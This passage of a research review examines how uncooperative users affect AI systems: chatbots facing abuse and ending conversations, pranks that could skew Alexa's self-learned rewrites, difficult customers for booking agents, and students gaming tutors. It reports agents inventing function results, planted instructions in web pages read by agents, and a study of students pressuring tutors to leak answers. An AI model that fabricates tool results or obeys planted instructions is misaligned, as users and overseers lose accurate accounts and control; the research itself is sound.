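| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
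| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |

Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 both offered to help in every final reply, but Claude Fable 5 did some work in only 7 of them, while Grok 4.5 did some in 44. A user with a broken program would take "I can help when you're ready" as a promise of a fix, and Grok 4.5 would usually have attempted one. The label doesn't cover whether the work was correct or part of the original task.

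Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 also show that a model can object and keep working, since each commented on the user's behavior in 36 of its 48 final replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, never mentioned the abuse, and in half of the conversations it left with a short message such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." The word "understood" makes it sound as if Gemini had interpreted the insults as a request to leave.

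Two models from one company can behave very differently. GPT-5.5 never ended a conversation for good and usually went on working, while GPT-5.6 Sol ended 15 and did some work in 12. A business that switched its customer service from one to the other would change how it treats angry customers, perhaps without realizing it. The models' behavior may also have changed since July.

Of 384 conversations, models permanently ended none in the first three turns, four at the fourth turn and 62 at the fifth. They may have reacted to the accumulated abuse or to the harsher wording of the last message. In a smaller comparison, where users stayed frustrated but never made personal insults, models permanently ended only one of 64 conversations. With insults, the same two scripts led to 11 permanent endings in 96 conversations. Ordinary frustration therefore seems unlikely to make a model end a conversation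 permanently, though the two conditions differed in several ways besides the insults.

A conversation can continue after a model writes "I'm leaving". In four cases, a model said it was ending the conversation at the fourth message. The researchers sent the fifth message anyway, and in three of those cases the model did not repeat its farewell. They tested the models through a programming interface, added no instructions of their own, and examined only the text. An app could close the chat after a farewell or leave it open.

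The labels for ending a conversation are fairly reliable. Their F1 score against human coders was 0.84, where 1 would mean that the automatic labels found every case and included no false positives. The score for stepping back was only 0.64 to 0.68. At least ten of Grok's 48 final replies must have been labelled both "stepped back" and "did some work", which also suggests that the stepping-back label is less reliable. The scripted user carried on whatever the reply, so the study doesn't show which kind of reply would have calmed a real person down.

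### Ending the conversation

Anthropic has given some Claude models the ability to end a chat, which it announced for two models in its consumer apps in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025). Claude may use it as a last resort, or when the user asks it to. The user then can't send new messages in that conversation, but can immediately start another one or edit an earlier message to continue from that point. Ending a chat by mistake therefore does little harm to an honest user, but the feature also barely hinders a determined abuser.

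The feature now enforces a rule in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". This version of the policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the ban covers only extreme cases in which cruelty has "no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research on the models remain allowed.

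Sood (2026) reports in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that ending the conversation is the main penalty and that the new rule doesn't explicitly mention bans. But the policy as a whole lets Anthropic warn, restrict or suspend anyone who breaks it. Claude can end conversations on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), but the policy also applies to people who use Claude through another company's product. In those cases, the other company presumably has to decide what happens to an abusive customer.

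Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends a chat, as Goa (2026) notes in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*. When the chat-ending feature was new, a reporter for The Decoder tried to trigger it, but Claude kept chatting (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*). One would expect this of a last resort, but without figures outsiders can't tell how often Claude leaves too early or stays too long.

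### Can abuse wrong the system?

Anthropic built the feature mainly for Claude's sake. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but argues that letting it end a conversation is an easy precaution in case it does. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4, the model strongly preferred to avoid harmful tasks, showed what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could.

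This evidence mostly concerns people who kept making seriously harmful requests, such as for sexual content involving children or help with terrorism, after Claude had refused. It is less informative about plain insults. And a model trained to refuse harmful requests would probably try to avoid them whether or not it felt anything.

Explicit estimates of whether AI is conscious don't settle much either. Goa reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself a 15–20% chance of being conscious, and that the researcher Kyle Fish had put the figure at 15% in 2025. The model's estimate depends on what it has read and how Anthropic trained it, so it is hardly independent evidence. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, and Pope Leo XIV both reject the idea that AI could be conscious, and Worswick calls chatbots "dumb as a rock".

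It is easy to make a language model sound distressed. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) describes a project called the AI Torture Chamber, which injects a pattern of numbers associated with pain into a small model, Qwen3-4B, while it writes. The model then produced sentences such as "I'm broken and I don't know if I can handle it." This shows that the pattern affects what the model writes about itself, but it can't show that the model felt pain, because a system that only represented the idea of pain could write the same sentence.

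The precautionary argument applies even if consciousness is unlikely, provided there is a small chance of harm and a remedy that barely inconveniences users. The August 2025 feature comes close to being such a remedy. The argument is harder to make when protecting the model would burden users more. If abuse can harm a model, Grok's tendency to keep working through insults may be the worst of the behaviors that Guey and colleagues observed. Otherwise, it is probably the most useful one for the person who needs the work done.

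### Habits towards people

Those who think the system feels nothing may still want to discourage abuse for the sake of the people around the user. Worswick did not want to provide "a punching bag for abusive users", because he thought some people struggle to separate how they talk to machines from how they talk to people. Dimitropoulos interviewed the psychologist Sabrina Romanoff, who likewise argues that people can try out aggression online and then carry it into their relationships.

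Cercas Curry and Rieser also want to discourage abuse because it might make users ruder to other people, and they did not think the systems' own well-being was at stake. They cite older research on how people treat computers socially, studies of violent video games and reports of children picking up bad manners from voice assistants. None of this work measures whether people who insult a chatbot become ruder to other people. Even a correlation would be weak evidence that one causes the other, since rude people are probably rude to both chatbots and people.

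The claim that abusing chatbots coarsens people is plausible but unproven until someone tests it. People who swear at a chatbot may instead be less likely to swear at a colleague afterwards. A useful test would randomly assign people to chatbots that tolerate abuse or object to it, and then observe how they treat a human stranger.

SmarterArticles adds that developers may train future models on records of how people treat current ones. The toxicity experiments support this concern, since they showed that a chatbot that learns to imitate abusive users becomes abusive itself. But developers can deal with that by filtering the data, regardless of how the chatbot responds to abuse.

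### Submissive replies and gender

Alexa had a female voice by default when Li and colleagues ran their experiment, and more than half of the offensive remarks they collected were sexual. They warn that a female-sounding assistant that smoothly changes the subject may reinforce stereotypes about how women should react to harassment. Users may also conclude that such remarks will go unchallenged elsewhere.

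Cercas Curry and Rieser cite an argument by Sheryl Brahnam, who studied abuse of virtual characters, that a female persona can fit a stereotype by playing along, retaliating or failing to understand. On this view, Mitsuku's comebacks would be no improvement on its earlier patience. A calm objection seems to avoid all three stereotypes, and in the Alexa experiment it was about as effective as avoidance when a new topic followed. The concern about stereotypes is weaker for a text assistant with no gendered name or voice.

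Cercas Curry and Rieser point out that developers judged these chatbots by customer satisfaction, so a system trained on those scores might learn to agree with its users, including those who harass it.

### Users who lose help

Ending a conversation can do the most damage when the abusive user needs help. Someone in a crisis may lash out at whoever answers. Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a conversation if users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, but this exception depends on Claude recognizing the risk, and an angry message may contain no sign of it. Users can open a new chat after Claude ends one, but someone desperate may not try again.

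Less dramatic cases are probably far more common. Much of the hostility towards current assistants seems to follow a mistake by the assistant, so a system that ends the conversation after an insult will often do so just after failing to help the user. For these users, a reply that briefly objects and then corrects the mistake seems better than an open invitation to come back later. The case for ending the conversation is stronger when a user makes threats, or continues to be cruel when there is no task left. Even then, the system can first tell the user where to find a human.

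## How do uncooperative users affect voice assistants and service agents?

Voice assistants often can't distinguish a prank from a misheard request or the sound of a television. Amazon's published method for learning from Alexa users pools requests from millions of customers, which limits the effect of scattered jokes, but it can still learn a wrong rule when many people behave the same way. Agents that make bookings and changes for customers also do worse when the customer is difficult. In simulations, customers who kept digressing lowered the agents' success rate by an average of 29%.

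### What speech adds

A voice assistant first has to detect whether someone is talking to it. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020) explains that smart speakers check every sound for a wake word such as "Alexa" before they send audio to the cloud. Other sounds can also activate them. Researchers from Northeastern University and Imperial College London played 125 hours of Netflix shows near smart speakers and found up to 19 accidental activations a day, according to RAIN News' *Research finds TV shows can cause up to 19 accidental smart speaker*.

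Television is still a problem for newer filters. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes a filter designed to ignore speech not meant for the device. Its most common false trigger is a question between television characters, such as "what did you say?", because the intonation resembles that of a user addressing a device. When two people talk at once, the filter may also suppress a real command. In preliminary tests with five speakers present, its F1 score fell below 0.75.

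Some developers now use language models to make these decisions. *SELMA* (2025) presents a single model that transcribes speech, detects the wake word and estimates whether the speech is meant for the device. Sowański and Leszczyński (2026), in *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations*, generated 62.3 hours of artificial conversations to train a system that separates commands from other talk once the wake word has activated it. Such systems estimate whether speech is addressed to the device, but not whether the speaker means it. For example, a child who says "Alexa, order a thousand balloons" in a game is addressing the device but may not want the order placed.

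A broadcast can give the same command in many homes at once. A Burger King advertisement once made smart speakers around the United States look up the ingredients of a Whopper, according to VentureBeat. Amazon tries to prevent this by comparing what a device picks up with audio fingerprints, which it sends out in advance for its own advertisements. For unexpected broadcasts, it checks whether the same audio has activated many devices at once, according to Engadget's *Alexa will stay calm during Amazon's Super Bowl ad* (2018). Amazon said this could keep 80 to 90 percent of devices from responding (Fortune, 2018). It presumably wouldn't catch a recording that someone plays in a single living room.

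Agents that read web pages, emails or documents face a similar problem in text, because an outsider can plant instructions there. The user may be cooperative and never see these instructions. Agents should generally treat such text as information rather than orders, and check with the user before doing anything that could have serious consequences.

### Why a log may not settle what happened

Suppose the log of a kitchen speaker contains the request "play theme", then "stop", then "play team by Lorde". This could mean that:

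- The user asked for "Team", and Alexa misheard it.
- The user wanted a theme tune, but a sister interrupted and asked for Lorde.
- A child asked for the most irritating theme tune available, and a parent put an end to it.

The text is the same in all three cases. The original recording might help, since a second voice would make a recognition error less likely, but it wouldn't show whether the first speaker was joking.

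### How Alexa learned from rephrased requests

Amazon learned from such logs anyway. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy et al., 2019) describes a system that had been running in Alexa for more than nine months. It looks for failed requests that customers rephrased successfully, and learns to replace the failed wording with the successful one. Customers don't have to confirm the change, because Amazon thought the extra question would itself be annoying.

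The system learns its rules in five steps:

1. Divide three months of anonymized requests into sessions. A session contains one customer's requests to one device, with at most 45 seconds between them.
2. Convert each request to a standard form, so that "play" and "put on" count as the same request when the title is the same.
3. Mark each session as a success or a failure. It is a failure if Alexa could not handle the last request or the customer said "stop" and asked for nothing else.
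4. Combine the sessions of millions of customers and calculate how often each request follows each other request.
5. For each request, find the later request that offers the best chance of success. If it beats the original, store the pair in a table.

The score for replacing request s with request t is

score(t) = P(success | t) × Σₙ P(t follows s after n steps)

and the system learns the rule only if the highest score exceeds P(success | s).

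Take the paper's own example, in which customers want the album "Despicable Me". Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects* explains that Alexa had misheard the title as "stickable me". Call this request A. In the sample sessions, four things follow A once each: A again, two other wrong interpretations (B and C), and failure. The correct request always follows B and C, and it always succeeds. If x is the chance of getting from A to the correct request, then

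x = ¼x + ¼ + ¼

so x = 2/3. Request A never succeeds by itself, so the system learns to replace it with the correct title.

Suppose the customer who gave up had a little brother who shouted "play fart noises", and the family let the noises play. The session would count as a success. The joke would score 1/3 and the correct title 2/3, so the rule would stay the same. But if a joke also replaced the correct request after B, the joke would score 2/3 and the correct title 1/3, and Alexa would play fart noises for the next customer who wanted "Despicable Me".

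Two jokes are enough here because the example has only three sessions. The deployed system needed more customers and interactions before it learned a rule. A request from someone else in the room has the same effect as a joke, because the published method groups requests by customer and device rather than by voice.

Pooling works well against pranks because different families make different jokes, but it works less well when people react alike. Amazon Science gives the example of customers who can't get Alexa to play a song and all ask for the same hit instead. One bad rule changed a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" to "Carter Four", and Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that such rules can arise when the original request temporarily fails. None of these customers was uncooperative. A joke that spread online might produce the same pattern, although the paper reports no such case.

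### Safeguards and results

Amazon reported several other safeguards. A blocklist removes a rule if the rewritten requests fail significantly more often than the originals. The system updates its table of rules every day and uses the most recent rule when two conflict. Annotators check a sample of requests each week.

The blocklist depends on a model that estimates failure from the user's words and Alexa's response. It should catch a rule that makes people say "stop", but it may miss one that amuses them. It may also take a long time to collect enough evidence about a rarely used rule.

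Annotators checked 5,679 rewrites and found 93.4% accurate, and helpful rewrites outnumbered harmful ones by about 12 to 1. In a test on live traffic lasting over two weeks, rewriting reduced failures by more than 30%. This is strong evidence that the method helped customers overall, but the test did not identify pranks, so it doesn't show how many became rules.

Later versions are designed to better distinguish corrections from new requests. In one session from *Contextual Rephrase Detection for Reducing Friction in Dialogue Systems* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a user asks how far away Twin Lakes is, gets no answer, then asks about Fort Dodge and Storm Lake. These are new questions, though the wording is nearly identical. The paper's model uses the whole conversation, including Alexa's replies and the time between requests. In sessions where people had identified a real rephrasing,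 it found the right one about 28 percentage points more often than the best model that compared requests in pairs. *Personalized Query Rewriting in Conversational AI Agents* (2020) kept cases in its training data where users had changed their minds, so that the model would learn when not to rewrite a request.

*Search based Self-Learning Query Rewrite System in Conversational AI* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2021) added a separate history for each user. "Turn on the moon light" may be a sensible request from someone with a lamp called "the moon" but a slip of the tongue from someone who wants the "Moonlight Sonata". Separate histories should also keep one family's jokes from affecting other families, but a joke has more influence in a short history than in a pool of millions.

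The rules can also distort the feedback that created them. If Alexa successfully changes "play theme" to "play team by Lorde", the logs make "play theme" look like a request that needs no correction. The system then drops the rule, and the errors return until it learns the rule again. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, fixed this by tracking what users said separately from what Alexa had changed it to. In six languages, this reduced failures by a further 23% to 31% compared with the older model. A popular rule can still suddenly become wrong. The system may then need about as much negative feedback to drop it as it once had positive feedback, so Amazon relied on other controls that reacted faster.

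### Voice assistants with language models

A table of rewrites works well for short commands that millions of people repeat. It is less useful for an assistant that runs on a large language model, because requests are longer and seldom recur word for word. The model can also often work out a garbled title without the table. But developers still have to decide whether a user's next words are a correction, as they do with implicit feedback in text chats.

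Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), in *Not All Speech Is Intent*, apply the idea to accidental activations. In their system for Samsung, a language model judges whether the user meant to activate the assistant. If the assistant responds and the user says "stop" or stays silent, the system treats the activation as probably accidental. If the assistant ignores a command and the user repeats it, the system treats the assistant's failure to respond as a mistake. The system stores a general description of each apparent mistake on the device and gives that description to the model in similar situations.

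In the main comparison, at one of three settings, this memory reduced wrong decisions from about 34% to 26%. The share of genuine requests that the assistant ignored fell from 10.9% to 6.5%. But the assistant still responded to 59% of accidental activations, and at a less cautious setting it responded to more of them with the memory than without it. Some of the test cases had also been used to build the memory.

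The paper's main result is a 54% reduction in errors on 180 separate cases. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the original model had been wrong on all of them, so random guessing would have corrected about half.

The researchers also built the memory from cases that human labelers had confirmed as mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a child says "stop" as a joke after a good response. Because the memory stays on the device, such pranks would mostly make the assistant worse for the child's own household.

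Training a model on such feedback is riskier, because removing the influence of bad feedback from a trained model is harder than deleting a bad rule from a table. Amazon developed a companion method that does this kind of training, turning successful rephrasings into examples for Alexa's language-understanding model. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting each feedback message into parts before a language model learns from it. Requirements for doing the task properly change the model's default behavior, wishes that apply only under certain conditions go to a separate component, and the system ignores anything with no reliable lesson. A joke belongs in the last group, but the system has to recognize it as a joke to ignore it.

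### Customers who don't cooperate with an agent

An agent that acts on requests can process a prank as a real order. By mid-2025, Taco Bell used voice AI at more than 500 drive-throughs, and the system had handled 2 million orders, according to United Nations University's *A Bold Leap into AI and a Quick Course Correction*. Jalopnik's *18,000 Waters In One Order Causes Taco Bell To Pause AI Drive-Through* reports that one customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, which The Wall Street Journal called trolling. Employees monitored nearly every order and stepped in when something went wrong, according to McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025). A limit on quantities would have stopped the 18,000-cup order whether the customer was joking or the system had misheard.

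Most difficult customers are less spectacular. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* examines how they affect tool agents, which are language models that complete tasks by calling software functions, for example to search for a train or book it. The researchers collected types of difficult customer from marketing research and types of difficult message from studies of chatbot users. They left out physical abuse, fraud and toxic content, and grouped most of the rest into four behaviors:

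- Requests for unavailable services, such as a window seat when the booking function has no seat option.
- Digressions from people who want a chat or constant attention. The simulated customer complains if the agent ignores them.
- Impatience, in the form of insults, threats and demands to hurry up. It begins when the agent fails or takes too long.
- Incomplete messages, such as "Book train, 2", or "I want to res" from someone who pressed enter too early.

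A language model plays the customer. To keep the task solvable, the simulator divides the customer's goal into pieces of information and tracks which ones the customer has given. If the customer tries to leave early, the simulator adds the missing pieces to the customer's message. Another check stops the customer from leaving while the agent still has work to do. A language model then reviews the conversation, and the researchers rerun it if the customer left out necessary information.

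The study tested five agents on 89 sets of travel bookings from the MultiWOZ dataset and 157 airline and retail tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. An agent succeeded only if the final database exactly matched the correct one. The table shows success rates on MultiWOZ, and its last column shows the five agents' average on τ-bench.

| Simulated customer | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235b | Llama-3.1-70b | Qwen3-30b | GPT-4.1-nano | τ-bench average |
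|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 92.7% | 77.8% | 62.6% | 48.3% | 23.6% | 29.7% |
| Unavailable services | 89.3% | 62.4% | 54.8% | 47.2% | 16.9% | 26.7% |
| Digressions | 89.3% | 57.3% | 49.4% | 27.2% | 9.8% | 22.7% |
| Impatience | 90.7% | 69.4% | 47.5% | 41.0% | 26.7% | 26.8% |
| Incomplete messages | 88.2% | 69.9% | 48.6% | 26.1% | 14.7% | 27.8% |

Digressions lowered success the most, by an average of 29% across both benchmarks relative to cooperative customers, compared with 18% for incomplete messages, 12% for unavailable services and 11% for impatience. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini handled any single behavior well, but its success rate fell to 76.1% when customers both digressed and sent incomplete messages. The strongest agents of late 2026, which were not tested, may well cope better.

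### How the failures arise

An agent can fail while holding a pleasant conversation. Suppose a customer who needs a train and a restaurant table gives the details of the train and asks which sights to visit. The failure might develop like this:

1. The agent finds a suitable train and recommends a museum.
2. The customer talks about the museum.
3. The agent answers, moves on to the restaurant and never calls the function that books the train.
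4. The database has no train booking, so the task counts as a failure.

The error counts fit this account. In 356 MultiWOZ conversations with each type of customer, Qwen3-235b failed to make any booking for part of the task 59 times when customers cooperated and 189 times when they digressed. Ignoring a digression can also backfire, because the customer then complains. GPT-4.1-nano drew the most complaints, and it ran out of its 30 permitted steps in 44% of conversations with digressing customers, up from 15% with cooperative ones. Raising the limit to 50 steps for the two weakest agents closed about a third of the gap, so most of it had other causes.

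When customers asked for something unavailable, some agents kept rereading the instructions for their functions as if they had missed an option. Qwen3-235b instead invented function results about 1.1 times per conversation, compared with 0.3 for cooperative customers. When customers sent incomplete messages, agents guessed the names of the settings that a function accepts. They hardly ever guessed on τ-bench, where they had the full instructions from the start, so developers can probably prevent much of the guessing by providing those instructions.

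Agents apologized more to impatient customers. On MultiWOZ, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's messages that contained an apology rose from 1% to 14%. The researchers suggest that apologies use up steps and provoke more anger. But GPT-4.1-nano and Llama-3.1-70b apologized about equally often, and of the two, impatience lowered only Llama's success rate on MultiWOZ, so apologies can't fully explain why impatience lowers success.

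Agents also tried to hand difficult customers to a human. In an earlier test with 240 conversations of each type, GPT-4.1-mini did this 17 times with cooperative customers and 87 times with impatient ones. The researchers removed the option from the main experiment because agents used it too much. Removing it makes the agents easier to compare, but a real company would probably keep the option, and an angry customer may welcome it.

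Training on conversations with difficult customers helped. After training only on cooperative conversations, a small model, Qwen2.5-3b, completed 91.6% of MultiWOZ tasks with cooperative customers but 61.2% when customers asked for unavailable services. Training on the same number of conversations, 60% of them with difficult customers, raised these figures to 93.5% and 85.7%.

### Do simulated customers resemble real ones?

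Nine people compared the new simulator with a simpler one that just tells a language model to be difficult, and judged the new one more realistic about 70% of the time. They did not compare it with real customers.

Studies that compared ordinary user simulators with real people found large differences. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared users simulated by 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong, and they often rated the agents more favorably.

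*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated customers overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. The simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

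*UserProxyBench* (2026) warns that a simulator may also break the test by mistake, by revealing information too early, inventing facts or stopping before the task is finished. The study of difficult customers uses checks that guard against some of these errors, especially stopping early. But these checks also make even its angriest customers supply every detail and stay until the agent has finished. Real customers can hang up, and some lie about what they bought. The success rates therefore apply to people who are annoying but honest and who still want the booking.

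The digressing customers may be unrealistic in the other direction, since many people who mention sightseeing would not mind if a booking agent ignored it. The study also does not estimate how common each behavior is. A company can use the results to find weaknesses in its agent, but it would need its own records to estimate how many bookings it is losing.

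## How do disengaged learners and patients affect tutoring and rehabilitation agents?

Tutoring and rehabilitation agents choose the next exercise by estimating something they can't observe, such as whether a student understands fractions or how much strain a patient's knee can take. They base the estimate on answers and reports that people may not try to get right. In tutoring, careless answers from some students can make a program's predictions worse for everyone. In rehabilitation, patients often report doing more exercise than they do. However, no published study seems to have measured uncooperative use of a conversational rehabilitation agent.

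### Gaming, wheel-spinning and off-task behavior

Students who game the system get through a tutoring program by guessing or drawing out hints and answers instead of learning. Many programs give hints in steps, and the last one, the bottom-out hint, contains the answer. Meng and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors*, present a test called DAS2, which uses these rules to sort sessions by what the logs contain:

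- Gaming. The student answers wrongly in under two seconds, goes straight to the bottom-out hint on a first attempt, or takes three or more hints in the space of five steps while responding in under 30 seconds each time.
- Wheel-spinning, or repeated practice without mastery. The student makes more than ten attempts at one skill without getting three in a row right, or more than eight attempts with fewer than 35% correct.
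- Off-task behavior. The student returns to the same session after a gap of 5 to 30 minutes.

A session counts as engaged if it contains no gaming or wheel-spinning and less than 10% off-task behavior. Sessions that fit no single category count as mixed.

A wheel-spinning student may be trying as hard as possible, so wheel-spinning doesn't count as uncooperative behavior. It matters here because it resembles gaming. Two people labeled 100 sessions from summaries of the logs, without seeing the labels from the rules. They agreed with each other on 84 sessions (a kappa of 0.78), and the rules matched them on 68 of those. But of the 21 sessions that the rules labeled as gaming, the two coders labeled only nine as gaming, seven as wheel-spinning, four as mixed and one as off-task. The gaming label therefore had a precision of 9/21, or 0.43. With so few sessions, the true figure could plausibly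 be anywhere from a quarter to almost two-thirds.

Many of the disputed sessions contained wrong answers and hints on a single skill, as you would expect from either a student who only wants the answer or one who is stuck. A program that blocked hints whenever these rules detected gaming would often block them for students who needed them. The coders had only the logs, and nobody asked the students what they had been trying to do.

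Estimates of how common gaming is vary as widely as those for abuse. The rules flagged gaming in 7.4% of sessions in one set of logs from ASSISTments, a math program, and in 31.2% of sessions in another dataset. If the precision of 0.43 applies to all the ASSISTments sessions, the first figure falls to about 3%. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 94% of students gamed the system. That figure is compatible with the lower ones because it counts students rather than sessions.

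### How a program misjudges what a student knows

Many tutoring programs keep a running estimate of the probability that a student knows a skill. A common method is Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, describe. It allows for two kinds of misleading answer. A student who knows the skill may slip and get a question wrong, with probability S, and one who doesn't may guess right, with probability G. If K is the current estimate that the student knows the skill, then

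P(correct) = K(1 − S) + (1 − K)G

After a correct answer, K becomes K(1 − S) / P(correct). After a wrong one, it becomes K·S / (1 − P(correct)). The program then adds (1 − K)T to the new K, because students who don't know the skill are assumed to have a chance T of learning it from each attempt.

In this example, S = 0.1, G = 0.2, T = 0.1 and the starting estimate is 40%. One student doesn't understand fractions and copies three answers from bottom-out hints. Another understands fractions well but clicks without reading because she wants to finish quickly, and gets three questions wrong.

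| Estimate that the student knows fractions | Copies correct answers | Clicks wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| After one answer | 77.5% | 16.9% |
| After two answers | 94.5% | 12.2% |
| After three answers | 98.9% | 11.5% |

The program now calculates that the first student almost certainly understands fractions and that the second fairly likely doesn't. It moves the first on to harder material and gives the second more fractions.

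The second mistake is easier to correct. If the careless student starts paying attention and gets the next three questions right, the estimate returns to 95%. The student who copied gets no more questions about fractions, so the program collects no evidence to correct its mistake. When that student later fails at algebra, the program may attribute the failure to algebra rather than fractions.

A program could count a step as wrong whenever the student asks for a hint. Copied answers would then no longer raise its estimate of what the student knows, but the program would underestimate students who learn from hints.

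### Damage to other students' estimates

The values of S, G and T usually come from the records of many students, so gaming can also affect students who never do it. Liu and colleagues treated this as data poisoning, although the students presumably don't intend to corrupt the data. The researchers used two sets of math records, one from 1,709 middle school students and one from 59 high school students. They altered 5%, 25% or 50% of the training data, trained three kinds of prediction model on it, and tested each model on unaltered records.

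Their measure was AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a model that guesses. Liu and colleagues simulated three behaviors:

- Random guessing, by changing correct answers to wrong ones. This lowered AUC by an average of 15.2%, and by 28% in the worst case.
- Hint abuse, by adding bursts of hint requests, half of them followed by a correct answer. This lowered AUC by 1.8%.
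- Trying each option in turn, by adding quick wrong answers followed by a right one. The average change was close to zero.

Guessing harmed the models far more than copying from hints did. The simulation probably overstates this harm, though, because it only turned right answers into wrong ones, and real guessers are sometimes right. The third behavior had a small effect, but a few wrong answers followed by a right one look like ordinary learning, so a model can predict them well without detecting that the student has learned nothing.

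The models used only the student, the skill and whether each answer was correct. A real program could also use response time and treat an answer given after one second as a warning sign. Liu and colleagues measured only the accuracy of predictions, so it is unclear how many students would have received the wrong exercises because of prediction errors.

### AI tutors with disengaged students

A tutor that runs on a large language model could in principle detect that a student is guessing and change its approach. Meng and Lin tested five such tutors, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with language models playing the students. Each tutor had 40 ten-turn conversations with each of five types of student: engaged, gaming, wheel-spinning, off-task and mixed. GPT-4o-mini graded the tutors on whether their replies were relevant, supported the student's thinking and drew the student back to the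 task.

Average scores changed by only 0.01 to 0.03 with the type of student, on a scale from 0 to 1, well below the 0.10 that Meng and Lin had set as a meaningful difference. The five tutors ranked in the same order for engaged and disengaged students, and also in conversations twice as long.

The tutors may have handled disengaged students well, but the grading was too unreliable to be sure. At first, GPT-4o-mini's relevance scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with human raters' scores. Better instructions raised this to 0.61, and the overall correlation reached 0.82, just short of the 0.85 target. GPT-4o-mini also overrated conversations with disengaged students slightly more than the others, which would hide part of any real drop in quality. When Claude 3.5 Haiku graded 200 of the conversations, some tutors in the middle of the ranking changed places.

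It is also hard to simulate a disengaged student. Meng and Lin compared GPT-4o, which they had only told how to behave, with a smaller model trained on real sessions. The trained model's response times were more realistic, but a classifier could identify the intended type of student from its behavior only 30% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4o and 20% for guessing. GPT-4o may have been producing caricatures, which are easier to tell apart than real students because real students are less consistent. No real students took part in the test of the tutors, so it doesn't show whether students would learn more from one tutor than another. All five models are well behind current ones.

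### What students use AI tutors for

Kobler and colleagues studied 500 conversations with real students, containing 12,650 messages. Four optional tools meant to guide students with questions and hints supplied 400 of the conversations. The other 100 came from StudyChat, an unrestricted assistant that students in a computer science course could use for all their coursework. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify whether students were mainly looking for answers or exploring the subject.

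Students mainly sought answers in 66.5% of conversations with the guided tools and 92% of those with StudyChat. Mainly exploratory conversations made up 15.5% with the guided tools and 2% with StudyChat. One of the guided tools, in a biochemistry course, got 59.7% of its semester's use in a single exam week. Even the most evenly used of the four had 41% in its busiest week. StudyChat had no such peaks, probably because students used it for weekly assignments.

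Kobler and colleagues conclude that the way a course deploys a tool matters more than the tool's design or what students prefer. Their data can't really separate these factors, because StudyChat differed from the other tools in its subject, students and lack of restrictions as well as its place in the course, and it was the only tool of its kind in the study.

The best comparison comes from the biochemistry course, where students used two tools in turn. The first asked guiding questions but gave answers when students pressed for them. The second required students to show some understanding before it gave answers. Students' resistance to guidance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.16 with the first tool and 0.33 with the second. This suggests that a tool's design affects resistance a good deal, but timing may also explain some of the difference, because students used the stricter tool later in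 the semester, when they were more tired and closer to their exams.

Teachers also wanted some of the answer-seeking. A tool for medical students scored lowest of the five for exploration, but its purpose was to let them practice on past exam questions. An automatic measure flagged students as just getting their assignments done in 72% of these conversations, while human raters found this in 7%.

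The paper is inconsistent about copying. According to its abstract, students copy assignment questions word for word to ask for solutions when a tool is part of the course, but according to its results, they rarely paste assignment text and usually rephrase the question. The human raters saw no sign of dependence on assignments in 81% of the conversations they checked.

User ratings would probably not have revealed any of this. In a separate set of 100 conversations between students and ChatGPT, satisfaction barely correlated with how exploratory a conversation was (−0.02). A student who gets a finished answer may be just as pleased as one who has learned something, so training a tutor on ratings would do little to stop it from simply giving answers.

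### Tutors that give the answer away

Many language models acting as tutors give in and reveal solutions when a student persists. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) tested this with 240 math word problems. The tutor had each solution and instructions not to reveal it. A second language model played a student who wanted the solution, and a third judged whether the tutor had given it away.

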